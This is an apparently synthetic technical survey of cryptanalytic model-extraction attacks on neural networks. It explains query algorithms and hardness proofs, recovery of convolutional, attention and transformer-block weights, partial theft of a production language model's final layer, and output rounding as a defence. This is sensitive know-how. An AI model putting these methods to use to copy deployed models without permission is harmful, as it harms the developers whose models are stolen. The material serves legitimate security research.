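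Most of the agreement on the synthetic data came from fitting the output layer. In a separate run on the first network, this step alone raised agreement from 14.34% to 100%. The fitted layer only has to separate the classes in the data, which it can do even if the copy's hidden neurons differ from the original's. The same kind of copy matched fewer than half of the labels on the wider inputs, which showed that its hidden neurons did differ.

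Two networks can give the same label on every possible input and still have different weights, as the networks with the weight vectors (2, −1) and (23, −16) do, so matching labels cannot show that the recovered weights are correct. In experiments, researchers can compare the recovered weights with the true ones, as Ito and colleagues did. An attacker without the true weights has to rely on the geometry, for example by checking that the decision boundary bends at new places where a recovered neuron should switch.

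## Query algorithms with proved guarantees

The attacks described so far worked on particular networks, but recovering four trained classifiers doesn't show that the same attack would work on a fifth. For a stronger result, learning theorists define a class of networks, prove that one algorithm succeeds on every network in it, and bound the number of queries and the computing time. A good bound is polynomial, so doubling the number of neurons multiplies the bound by at most a fixed factor, such as 8 or 16. An exponential bound can double with each extra neuron.

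Success usually means a small squared error, averaged over Gaussian random inputs. This limits how often the copy can be far off. If the mean squared error is 10⁻⁸, the copy's output differs from the original network's by more than 0.01 on at most one input in 10,000.

### Every network with one hidden layer

Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, proved a guarantee of this kind for every ReLU network with one hidden layer. They rescale the network's k neurons so that every outgoing weight is 1 or −1. After rescaling, let R be an upper bound on the length of each weight vector and B an upper bound on the size of each offset. For any ε > 0, their algorithm finds a copy of the network with squared error at most ε. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in k, R, B, 1/ε and the number of inputs, d. The algorithm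 is randomised and can fail, but making failure much rarer adds little to the number of queries or the running time. The network can have more neurons than inputs, and several neurons can share a boundary.

The simple attack fails on some of these networks because bisection can miss a corner. Take this network with one input:

max(0, x − a) + max(0, x − a − 0.001) − max(0, 2x − 2a − 0.001).

Suppose a network outputs zero everywhere except between a and a + 0.001, where the output rises to 0.0005 and falls back to zero. The slope is zero at both ends of a long line segment and almost certainly at its midpoint too, so the attacker can't tell which half contains the bump. If the bump could be anywhere in a stretch of length 10, finding it can take about 10,000 evenly spaced queries.

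An approximate copy can omit this bump, because the bump's mean square over Gaussian inputs is at most about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. Only wider bumps matter, and the attacker can find those by searching at a fixed spacing. This search still takes more queries than bisection. With weights of this size, the narrowest bump that matters has a width proportional to the cube root of ε, so a thousandfold smaller error can require ten times as many queries. The bound therefore has to grow with a power of 1/ε, not just with its logarithm.

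The algorithm picks a random line and cuts a long stretch of it into short, equal intervals. It measures the gradient at the midpoint of each interval, subtracts the gradients for every pair of intervals, and treats each difference as a candidate for a neuron's weight vector. It calculates the offsets in the same way. On the x₁ axis, the two-neuron example network from the earlier sections has gradients (0, 0), (12, −6) and (11, −10). The differences include (12, −6) and (−1, −4), which belong to neurons A and B, and (11, −10), which belongs to neither. A linear regression then finds the combination of candidates that best reproduces the network's answers, and it can give the false candidate a coefficient of zero.

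Two critical points can fall in the same interval. Chen, Klivans and Meka proved that this is unlikely on a random line unless the two neurons have nearly the same boundary. If they do, the attacker can merge them. Suppose the network contains max(0, s) + max(0, s + 0.001), where s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 1. Across both boundaries, the gradient changes by (4, −2), and the attacker records the single neuron max(0, 2s + 0.001). The error from merging is the bump described above, which is at most 0.0005 high.

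Sometimes the two jumps cancel, leaving nothing to record. For example, max(0, s) − max(0, −s) has no corner because it equals s. The regression therefore includes a linear function as well as the candidate neurons. The general theorem is that two neurons or one linear function can approximate any cluster of neurons with nearly the same boundary.

Merging is also why the algorithm doesn't recover the weights. Two boundaries can be so close together that no fixed number of queries would separate them, so no algorithm could find the weights of every network in this class. The copy can also have far more neurons than the original, since every pair of intervals contributes a candidate.

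### Exact copies of networks in general position

An attacker can do better by excluding networks with unlikely coincidences. Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, gave an algorithm whose copy has the same output as the original on every input. For one hidden layer, their main conditions are:

- Each boundary belongs to only one neuron, and no two boundaries are nearly parallel.
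- No boundary is nearly parallel to a coordinate axis, so none of a neuron's weights is close to zero compared with the length of its weight vector.
- Along each axis, the critical points are not too close to each other or to the origin, and not too far away.
- Along each axis, no two straight segments of the output have the same formula.

The last condition rules out the bump, because the output is zero on both sides of it. Without such repeats, bisection works.

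The algorithm needs at most h·d + h·log(1/γ) queries, up to a constant factor, where h is the number of hidden neurons and γ is the margin by which the network meets these conditions. The first term is the number of weights in the hidden layer. The algorithm works for any number of neurons because it guesses their signs and corrects wrong guesses with a linear function, as described earlier.

Weights drawn from a continuous distribution have zero probability of producing a network that fails the conditions for every γ. Daniely and Granot expect trained networks to meet the conditions too, since training starts from random weights. This is plausible, but they don't prove it. They also warn that pruning, which sets some weights to exactly zero, can make a network fail the conditions.

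Recovering a network with two hidden layers requires two further assumptions. One is that the first layer has no more neurons than the network has inputs, and that its weight vectors are linearly independent. The other is that changing the output of any first-layer neuron always changes the network's output. This fails if every second-layer neuron can be inactive at once, but it holds for most choices of weights if the second layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first.

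The attacker finds the critical points on one axis, works out the boundary through each, and keeps the boundaries that never bend, which belong to the first layer. The attacker then finds the signs by taking small steps that affect one neuron at a time.

The attacker can now send any non-negative numbers to the second layer. Suppose A and B form the first layer and the attacker wants them to output 2 and 3. Solving 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 = 2 and x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 = 3 gives the query (1, 1). The remaining layers form a network with one hidden layer, and a version of the first algorithm adapted to non-negative inputs recovers it. The whole attack runs in time polynomial in the layer sizes and log(1/γ).

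### What choosing the inputs buys

Learning from random examples is much harder, even with one hidden layer. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, October 2026) gave the first algorithm with a running time polynomial in the number of inputs d, the number of neurons k and 1/ε. The proof requires every outgoing weight to be positive and every offset to be zero. When the outgoing weights can have either sign, the best bound the paper reports is (dk/ε)^O(k), so the exponent grows with the number of neurons. Other algorithms recover the weights from random examples, but only under assumptions such as linearly independent weight vectors.

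To test whether a direction v is close to some neuron's weight vector, the new algorithm multiplies each output by a polynomial in v·x and averages the results. With a polynomial of even degree p, each neuron adds its outgoing weight times cosᵖθ to the average, where θ is the angle between v and its weight vector. For p = 100, a neuron at 5 degrees adds 0.68 times its outgoing weight, and one at 30 degrees adds less than a millionth of its outgoing weight. If all the outgoing weights are positive, a large average means that some neuron is close to v. With mixed signs, the contributions of two neurons close to v can cancel, so the test can miss both. Earlier lower bounds show that no efficient algorithm based only on averages of this kind can learn general networks with mixed signs.

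An attacker who chooses the queries can avoid this problem by measuring the slope on both sides of a single boundary, where only one neuron's contribution changes. Chen, Klivans and Meka's guarantee therefore covers mixed signs and offsets.

There is evidence that no efficient algorithm can learn every network with two hidden layers from random examples. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) bases this on a problem called learning with rounding (LWR). Someone chooses a secret list of whole numbers w. For each random list x, they compute w·x, take the remainder after division by q, and round it to one of p levels. With q = 16 and p = 4, a remainder of 7 becomes 7 × 4/16 = 1.75, which rounds to 2. The task is to tell these results from random numbers. Cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can do this, but a polynomial-time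 algorithm for learning networks with two hidden layers would do it in only slightly more than polynomial time.

They also proved, without any cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can succeed using only approximate averages over the examples. This rules out most known methods with proved guarantees, including noisy gradient descent. It doesn't rule out every method, because Gaussian elimination can learn some of the networks used in the proof.

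Papers on this subject count depth differently. Daniely and Granot count layers of weights, so their "three-layer" network has two hidden layers. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues count hidden layers, so they would say the same network has depth two. The two results for two hidden layers don't settle how much queries help, because one covers only networks in general position and the other concerns networks built to be hard.

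### Deep networks that resist every query

Chen, Gollakota and colleagues also proved that some deeper networks are hard to learn even if the attacker can choose every input. They start from a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to turn each string of bits into a 0 or a 1. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can predict the result for a new string noticeably better than chance, even after seeing the results for many other strings of its choice.

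A network takes real numbers, so its first layer converts each input to a bit according to its sign. For example, (0.8, −1.3, 2.1) becomes 101. A ReLU network can't jump from 0 to 1, so the conversion fails when an input is very close to zero. Another part of the network forces the output to zero in those cases.

This construction defeats the slope-based attacks because the answer to any real-valued query depends only on the pseudorandom bit for its signs and on parts of the network that are the same for every key. The attacker can see the slope change where an input is close to zero, but learns nothing from this about the neurons that contain the key. Anyone who could copy the network with a mean squared error of 1/16 could also predict the pseudorandom function, which would contradict the assumption that it is secure.

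The conversion adds two hidden layers to the layers that compute the pseudorandom function. One such function needs four layers, so some networks with six hidden layers are hard. Its security rests on the decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH) assumption that, in a suitable mathematical group, someone who sees g, gᵃ and gᵇ can't tell gᵃᵇ from a random element. The security of a second function rests on learning with errors (LWE), which is like LWR but adds small random errors instead of rounding. This function gives hard networks with a fixed number of hidden layers, but the proof doesn't specify that number.

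The DDH assumption is now in some doubt. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses affect DDH. A large quantum computer would break DDH in any case.

LWE has not been broken. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards, some of which rest on structured versions of LWE, which use lists of numbers with extra algebraic patterns. In November Anthropic had separately published a quantum attack on certain structured versions. The hardness proofs use plain LWE and LWR, without these patterns. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, Anthropic reported no better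 attack on unstructured systems, and some of its other results strengthen the case for them. LWR has slightly weaker support than LWE, because the known proofs linking it to LWE limit the number of examples for the values of q used here.

These results leave a gap between one hidden layer, where queries are enough for every network, and six. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues note that closing this gap is closely related to an old open question about how shallow a circuit can be and still compute a pseudorandom function. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) proves that queries are enough for some networks with any fixed number of layers, but these networks use powers instead of ReLUs, and their output must be a convex function of the input. Its query bound includes the width raised to a power that grows with the square of the number of layers. A later section covers query algorithms for attention,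 the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a text.

### Hard networks and trained networks

Liu and colleagues recovered most of the effective weights of two trained networks with eight hidden layers, two more than the DDH result requires. This is consistent with the hardness proof, which shows that no efficient algorithm works on every network of that depth. Someone would have to build the hard networks in the proof around a secret key. Ordinary training on examples of such a network's outputs could not reproduce it, because the training would then be an efficient learning algorithm, which the proof rules out. The proof also concerns how the required computation grows with the size of the network, so it doesn't give a minimum amount of computation for attacking a network with eight neurons per layer.

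If LWE is hard, no attack can recover every deep ReLU network in polynomial time, even with raw outputs. Carlini and colleagues described their label-only attack on deep networks as polynomial, but any such claim needs conditions on the weights. Ito and colleagues raised a similar objection after measuring how rarely some neurons switch in trained networks. Nobody has proved that trained deep networks meet conditions under which an attack is guaranteed to succeed, so the evidence that attackers can recover them comes from experiments.

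### The need for exact answers

The guarantees proved by Chen, Klivans and Meka, and by Daniely and Granot, assume that every answer is an exact real number. Chen, Klivans and Meka's algorithm calculates gradients from the differences between nearby answers. To halve the copy's root-mean-square error, it needs intervals about 23 times shorter, and the steps it uses to measure gradients shrink by the same factor. If the service rounds its answers, the error this causes in each gradient can then be about 23 times larger.

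Daniely and Granot's result can require even more precision. They proved that, for a network with d inputs, changing every weight by a random amount of up to 2⁻ᵈ almost always gives a margin large enough for a polynomial number of queries. With 784 inputs, 2⁻ᵈ is about 10⁻²³⁶, far below the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic. A tiny margin adds few queries because the bound depends on the margin only through its logarithm, but the attacker may need answers with hundreds of digits. Daniely and Granot leave the case of limited precision open.

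Chen, Klivans and Meka suggest that a service might make extraction provably hard by adding the right kind of noise, but they don't prove it. Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that, under a cryptographic assumption, small Gaussian noise makes some networks with one hidden layer hard to learn from random examples. That proof doesn't cover an attacker who can choose queries and average repeated answers. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma give a guarantee for a single neuron when some answers are deliberately false.

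## Recovering convolutional and transformer networks

The attacks described so far work on fully connected networks, mostly with ReLU neurons. Image classifiers often have convolutional layers, and language models are transformers, whose attention layers are not piecewise linear. To attack these networks, researchers have had to find other features of the answers that depend on only a few unknown weights.

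### Convolution, recurrence and smooth neurons

A convolutional layer applies a small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position in an image. Max pooling then keeps only the largest output in each small window. This hides many ReLU critical points, because an output close to zero often isn't the largest in its window. But it also creates a new kind of critical point, where two outputs in a window tie for the largest. Suppose a kernel with weights k₁ and k₂ moves along a row of three pixels, and its two outputs tie at the pixels (3, 1, 5). Then 3k₁ + k₂ = k₁ + 5k₂, so k₁ = 2k₂. The kernel's offset is added to both outputs, so it cancels. *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) recovers the kernel from these ties, then uses one or a few ReLU critical points to find the offset.

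They tested this on a modern version of LeNet-5, a classic network for reading handwritten digits. From its raw outputs they recovered both convolutional layers and 93.33% of the weights in the first fully connected layer. They could not recover the rest because some neurons never switched. On a smaller version, with a single fully connected layer of 20 neurons, they recovered every parameter to within 7 × 10⁻⁹, using about 210 million queries. The ties also bend the decision boundary, so Chen and colleagues could extend their label-only attack to networks with max pooling. Average pooling is easier because it is linear and adds no critical points. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on networks with average pooling that uses labels. Liu and colleagues could also infer the kernel's size from the positions of the nonzero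 weights, because a convolutional neuron has zero weights outside the patch of image that its kernel covers.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and reuses the same weights at each step. In *Beyond Feedforward Networks*, Wei, Lei and colleagues (2026) choose inputs that make it behave like an ordinary network whose depth depends on the number of recurrent layers, not on the length of the sequence. The weights recovered for the previous and current states may have their neurons in different orders and at different scales, so the attacker has to reconcile the two sets. The attack worked on networks with up to three recurrent layers, whether the attacker saw raw outputs or labels.

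Smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU have no corner. SiLU, for example, is s/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which bends gradually from near zero to near s. These functions are almost straight outside a narrow region, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) compares the nearly linear zones on either side. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions* (Qi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) covers several other functions, including Leaky ReLU and the step function.

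Another approach measures curvature, meaning the second derivatives of the output. A smooth neuron with weights (2, −1) contributes a multiple of the matrix with rows (4, −2) and (−2, 1). This is the outer product of the weight vector with itself, so it gives the weight direction up to sign. A layer's second derivatives mix the matrices of all its neurons in proportions that differ from output to output, and an attacker with enough mixtures can separate them. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) recovers weight directions this way for single layers of trained image transformers, with 8,193 queries each. The average cosine between recovered and true directions was 0.92 for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU, which correspond to angles of about 23 and 20 degrees and are far less precise than the ReLU attacks. Hasan and Vassilev then fitted the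 remaining parameters to further answers. The whole classifier predicted the same class on more than 92% of images when the copied layer replaced the original. The attack needs direct access to the layer's inputs and outputs, which an ordinary prediction service doesn't give.

### Attention with one head

A transformer represents each token, or piece of text, as a vector of d numbers. An attention layer combines the vectors in a sequence. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, start with the simplest version, which has one attention unit, or head, and returns a single number. For a sequence x₁, …, x_N, the head gives each token the score xᵢᵀWx_N, where W is a d × d score matrix. The softmax function turns the scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1, each proportional to e raised to the token's score. The output is the weighted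 average of the numbers xᵢ·v, where v is the value vector.

The attacker wants W and v. Take an example with d = 2 and v = (3, 2).

When the input is a single token, its attention weight is 1 whatever W is, so the layer returns x₁·v. The layer returns 3 for the token (1, 0) and 2 for the token (0, 1), so the value vector v is (3, 2).

With two tokens, the first token's attention weight depends only on the difference between the two scores, through the S-shaped curve used in logistic regression. Suppose the attacker sends (2, 0) followed by (1, 0). The tokens' values are 6 and 3, and the layer returns 5.1932. The first token's attention weight is then (5.1932 − 3)/(6 − 3) = 0.7311, so the first score minus the second is ln(0.7311/0.2689) = 1. The first token minus the last is (1, 0), and the last token is (1, 0), so this score difference is the top left entry of W. Sending (1, 1) followed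 by (1, 0) returns 3.5379. The values are 5 and 3, so the first token's attention weight is 0.2689, and the entry below the top left one is −1. Two more queries ending in (0, 1) give the second column.

The whole attack takes d + d² queries, or six here. If an entry of v is zero, the corresponding pair of tokens has equal values, and the attacker can't tell from the answer how the layer weighted them. The attacker can then also change the first token along a second coordinate where v is not zero. The method fails only if every entry of v is zero, because the layer then always returns zero and no query reveals W. This guarantee is stronger than those for a hidden layer of ReLU neurons, where exact recovery requires weights in general position.

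In practice W is the product of two thin matrices, so its rank is at most the head's dimension r, and it has fewer than d² independent entries. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that a number of queries proportional to rd is then enough. They mention 128 and 4,096 as typical values of r and d, for which d² is 32 times rd. They also proved that the method tolerates small errors in the answers. The logarithm magnifies errors when an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, so they scale the tokens to keep the attention weights between about 0.38 and 0.62.

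The attack extends to an attention head followed by a layer of ReLU neurons without offsets. Negating every token negates the attention output but leaves the scores unchanged, since each score involves a product of two tokens. The attacker subtracts the answer to the negated query from the answer to the original. Because max(0, s) − max(0, −s) = s, this removes the ReLUs and leaves the answer of a plain attention head. One-token queries isolate the ReLU layer, which the attacker needs another algorithm to recover.

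### Several heads

Transformers usually have several heads in each attention layer, and the heads' outputs are added together. If two heads have the same score matrix, they assign the same attention weights on every input, so the answers depend only on the sum of their value vectors. The same ambiguity arises when two ReLU neurons share a boundary. Bhattamishra and colleagues could separate the heads only if each head used its own known part of the input space, at right angles to the others.

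Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, removed this condition by repeating tokens. They send one token q + u followed by m copies of q, and subtract the answer to q alone. Each head then contributes

c·r/(m + r),

where c is the difference between the two tokens' values in that head and ln r is the difference between their scores. Suppose one head has r = 2 and c = 3, and another has r = 4 and c = 1. For m = 1, 2, 3 and 4, the results are 2.8, 2.167, 1.771 and 1.5. Only one pair of such fractions fits all four exact numbers, so the attacker can calculate both heads' values of r and c.

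The calculation doesn't show which head is which, so if the attacker repeats it with a different u, the two lists may come out in different orders. A further query with the sum of the two displacements lets the attacker match the lists, because the differences in score and value add up only when they belong to the same head. For H heads, the attack needs exactly 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, which is 131,057 for eight heads and d = 64.

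Kim and Kim proved that this works with probability one if the heads have different score matrices and nonzero value vectors, after merging any heads that share a score matrix. The attacker must know the number of heads or an upper limit on it. The proof also assumes exact answers and exact arithmetic, which is a serious restriction. When two heads have nearly equal r, their fractions almost merge, and Kim and Kim constructed two-head models in which the errors can grow without limit. Their own calculations used 180 digits. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) also separates heads by repeating tokens.

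### A complete transformer block

A real transformer block surrounds attention with other operations that hide its output. On 3 December 2026, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, presented an attack on a complete block. It contains:

- two normalisation steps, which rescale a vector to a roughly standard size;
- an attention layer with several heads;
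- a feed-forward layer, made either of ReLU neurons with offsets or of SwiGLU neurons, which multiply one weighted sum by the SiLU of another;
- two residual connections, which add the input of each layer back to its output.

For the last token x, the block computes z = x + attention, then returns z + F(z), where F is the second normalisation and the feed-forward layer. The attacker chooses the token vectors, up to a limit on their length, and sees only the vector returned for the last token. The attention output and z stay hidden, so the attacker can't study the attention layer or the feed-forward layer alone. The attack has four stages.

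The first stage finds the combined effect of all the heads' value matrices, a matrix M. The attacker ends the sequence with a token of zeros, so every score is zero and every token gets the same attention weight, whatever the score matrices are. If the rest of the sequence consists of copies of one token and further zeros, z is t·k, where k is the normalised token multiplied by M, scaled to unit input length, and t depends on the number of copies. Normalisation removes most of the effect of t on the feed-forward layer, just as it maps (3, 4) and (6, 8) to almost the same vector. The answer is therefore close to a constant plus t·k, and its slope in t gives an estimate of k, which Zheng and colleagues correct for the small remaining effect of t on the feed-forward layer. With SwiGLU, which has no offsets, they instead compare the answers to a very small token and its negative.

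Once M is known, the attacker can isolate the feed-forward layer in the second stage. For a single token, the attention weight is 1, so the attacker can calculate z and subtract it from the answer. Each query then gives one input and output of the feed-forward layer. Rounding in a 16-bit model would hide the small steps needed to find critical points, so the attacker instead trains a new network to reproduce these pairs. For ReLU neurons, the new network has twice as many neurons as the original layer. The attacker merges neurons with the same boundary, keeps the ones that matter most, and works out which side of each boundary is active. For SwiGLU, the attacker also trains a wider network, but finds the weight directions from its second derivatives, much as in the curvature attack.

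In the third stage, the attacker works backwards through the known feed-forward layer to find the attention output z. Several values of z may give the same answer, so the attacker queries both a sequence and its negative. These produce z and −z, which gives 2d equations for d unknowns. To solve them, the attacker starts from a sequence of identical tokens, for which z is already known, and moves towards the target sequence, updating the solution along the way.

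The attacker then separates the heads with sequences arranged symmetrically around the last token. On these sequences, each head's response is a known curve applied to one unknown score, and comparing the response's slopes at several points reveals each head's value direction. Two-token queries like those used for a single head then give each head's full value and score matrices. The matrices have low rank, so the attacker measures only part of each score matrix and calculates the rest.

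The last stage adjusts all the recovered parameters together, using answers the attacker already has, until the copy reproduces the complete block's answers as closely as possible. Without this adjustment, errors from earlier stages would carry over into the copy.

As with ReLU networks, some quantities cannot be recovered. The attack finds the two matrices that determine each attention head's effect, but not the four matrices whose products form them. It also merges the normalisation steps' learned scale factors into the neighbouring weights.

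Zheng and colleagues tested five block sizes with each kind of feed-forward layer and four number formats. All 72 runs succeeded. The largest blocks had token vectors of 256 numbers, eight heads and 1,024 feed-forward neurons, with 788,224 parameters for ReLU and 1,049,088 for SwiGLU. Attacking them took between 0.26 and 0.47 queries per parameter. Fewer queries than parameters can be enough because each answer contains 256 numbers. For the largest SwiGLU block, 268,088 queries returned about 65 numbers per parameter.

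The table gives relative errors. The second column covers all the runs, with each copy tested on 256 new random sequences. The other columns compare recovered and true parameters in the largest ReLU block. FP64 is a 64-bit format, FP32 is 32-bit, and FP16 and BF16 are both 16-bit.

| Number format | Largest output error | Worst neuron | Worst head |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
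| FP32 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| FP16 | 0.11% | 1.2% | 0.14% |
| BF16 | 0.82% | 3.1% | 1.1% |

These attacks are complete and use only queries, and the parameter errors show that the copies match the original networks' weights as well as their outputs. But the mathematical results behind the stages assume exact answers, and there is no guarantee that training the wider network will find every neuron. The evidence that it does comes from blocks with random weights, which are a favourable case. Zheng and colleagues drew small offsets, so nearly every ReLU neuron should be active on between about a third and two thirds of inputs. Trained deep networks have some neurons that almost never switch between active and inactive, and these would be much harder to fit.

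The block also has no positional encoding, which represents each token's place in the sequence. Without it, copies of a token are interchangeable, and the first stage relies on this. Zheng and colleagues describe a method that Lin and colleagues published in November 2026 for transformers with several layers and a known positional encoding. The method needs the final vectors at every position, not only at the last one, and its tests used small synthetic models and 128-bit arithmetic.

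### The last layer of a production model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues had already recovered part of a commercial language model in 2024 (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*). They recovered the hidden dimension, which is the length of the vectors inside the model, and the matrix that turns the final vector into scores for the next token.

The attack works because this matrix produces many scores from far fewer numbers. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden dimension of two, and its last layer turns the hidden vector (a, b) into the scores (a, b, a + b, 2a − b). One prompt might lead to the hidden vector (1, 2) and another to (3, 1). The attacker sees only the scores:

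- (1, 2, 3, 0) for the first prompt;
- (3, 1, 4, 5) for the second.

A third prompt returns (5, 0, 5, 10), which is twice the second list minus the first. Every other prompt also returns a combination of the first two lists. The number of independent lists therefore equals the hidden dimension, provided the prompts produce enough different hidden vectors.

The two lists also determine the last layer's matrix, up to an unknown invertible 2 × 2 matrix. The attacker can't remove this ambiguity from the scores alone, because changing the hidden vectors' coordinates and adjusting the last layer to match leaves every score unchanged. The same reasoning applies to a real model, whose hidden dimension is in the thousands and whose vocabulary is many times larger. Rounding makes the lists only approximately dependent, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop in the sizes of the independent components.

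Carlini, Paleka and colleagues extracted the whole matrix for two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20, and found hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. The service didn't return complete lists of scores, so the researchers reconstructed the lists by combining two options, one that raised the scores of chosen tokens and one that reported the probabilities of the most likely tokens. OpenAI and Google later changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

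### From one block to a deployed language model

The 2024 attack recovered only the last layer of a deployed model. The 2026 attack recovered attention and feed-forward weights, but it required conditions that no ordinary customer of a language model has.

The block attack uses a vector of zeros, the negative of a token's vector, and vectors slightly different from a token's. A customer can't send any of these, because the customer sends text and the service looks up each token's vector in a fixed table. The customer also doesn't see the vector that leaves a block, because the service passes it through many more blocks and returns text, sometimes with a few probabilities. Someone attacking the first block would have to account for the unknown blocks after it, and someone attacking a later block would have to control its input through the earlier ones.

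Some systems allow access to a single block. Hasan and Vassilev mention services that split a model between machines or let customers run its parts separately. Even with that access, the attack would have to handle trained weights and positional encodings, which Zheng and colleagues leave to future work, along with blocks in sequence. None of these attacks has recovered the attention or feed-forward weights of a deployed language model.

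## Answers with small errors: rounding and limited precision

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, and some services round their answers further, so almost every answer contains a small error. Ordinary users rarely notice these errors, but they matter to an attacker. Most attacks on raw outputs calculate slopes by dividing the difference between two answers by the small distance between their inputs, which magnifies the errors.

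### How wide a window to use

If a service rounds each answer to the nearest multiple of s, each answer is wrong by at most s/2. To measure the slope at a point, the attacker queries two inputs, one at distance R on either side of it, and divides the difference between the answers by 2R. The difference is wrong by at most s, so the slope is wrong by at most s/(2R), which shrinks as R grows.

The network 6·max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 1) − max(0, x₁ + 4x₂ − 2) + 1 shows where this stops working. On the x₁ axis, its slope is 12 between neuron A's boundary at −0.5 and neuron B's at 2. Suppose the service rounds to whole numbers, so s = 1, and the attacker centres the window at 0.75:

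| R | True answers | Rounded answers | Measured slope | s/(2R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.88 and 16.12 | 16 and 16 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 15.4 and 16.6 | 15 and 17 | 20 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 1.6 and 30.4 | 2 and 30 | 11.67 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1 and 39.25 | 1 and 39 | 9.5 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the error of 2.5 is ten times the bound because the window extends past both boundaries, so the measured slope combines the slopes of three linear regions. The attacker therefore wants the widest window that stays inside one region. If the region has width D, the best guarantee from two answers is an error of at most s/D. Adding neurons usually makes the regions narrower, so the same rounding allows a larger error in the slope.

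The formula that measures a neuron's jump from three answers has the same weakness. With a step of ε, rounding can change the result by up to 2s/ε. Rounding is a bigger problem for smooth neurons, because the attacker needs second derivatives. Zheng and colleagues point out that these magnify rounding errors by 1/ε², a factor of a million for a step of 0.001.

### Why rounding stops the attack of 2020

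Carlini and colleagues expected that adding noise to a model's computation would easily break their attack. *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a student project at MIT by Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, tests whether rounding the outputs would also break it. It describes the rounding by a number of bits N, with s = 2^(1−N), so s is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for N = 32.

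According to Noman and colleagues, the 2020 attack relies on differences of about 10⁻¹¹ or less between answers. With N = 32, two answers that should differ by 10⁻¹¹ are rounded to the same number about 98% of the time. Otherwise they differ by a full rounding step, which is nearly 50 times the true difference. Moving the inputs further apart doesn't solve the problem. With inputs 10⁻⁶ apart, the error in a jump can still reach about 0.001, but the attack requires two signatures of the same neuron to agree to within about 10⁻⁵.

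Noman and colleagues ran the original attack on three small architectures, with three networks of each. It succeeded on eight of the nine networks at N = 64, which is effectively no rounding, and on none at N = 32 or below. At N = 32, the average rounding error was about 10⁻¹⁰ of the average output, which few users would notice. They wrongly call this error smaller than the noise of 64-bit arithmetic, since 64-bit numbers near 1 are only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart.

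Rounding the weights gives much less protection than rounding the outputs, which turns the network's function into a staircase whose slope is zero almost everywhere. Suppose a service rounds the weights (2.03, −0.98) to (2, −1) and then computes its answers at full precision. The network is still piecewise linear, and the attacker recovers (2, −1), the weights the service actually uses. In the experiments, the original attack stayed nearly perfect with 16-bit weights and failed only at 8 bits.

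### Measuring slopes on a staircase

Noman and colleagues then adapted the attack to rounded answers, which change in steps. They start with a small window and repeatedly quadruple its width until the answers at its two ends are at least 64 steps apart. Rounding can change this difference by at most one step, so the slope is accurate to about 1.6%. If the region is too small for a 64-step difference, they accept a difference of as few as four steps.

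A third query, at the midpoint, checks whether the window has crossed a boundary. The window passes if the middle answer differs from the average of the two end answers by at most 1.5 steps or 10% of the difference between the end answers, whichever is larger. In the example, the window with R = 2 fails because the ends average 20 and the middle answer is 16, a gap of 4, which exceeds the allowance of 3.8. The check doesn't catch every bad slope, however. The window with R = 1.5 passes, even though it also crosses both boundaries and gives a slope of 11 instead of 12.

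The rest of the attack resembles the algorithm of Chen, Klivans and Meka, except that the attacker searches many lines and subtracts only neighbouring gradients. The attacker collects about 200 candidate weight vectors, groups those with similar directions, and takes the median of each group, which limits the influence of bad slopes. The attacker then completes the copy by searching over the signs and fitting the output layer by least squares. The sign search takes time exponential in the number of neurons, so the method suits only narrow layers.

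The table shows how often each attack succeeded. A dash means that Noman and colleagues give no figure.

| N | Step s | Average relative output error | Original attack | Adapted attack, 20-10-1 | Adapted attack, 40-20-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 of 9 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | – | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 18 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | – | – | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
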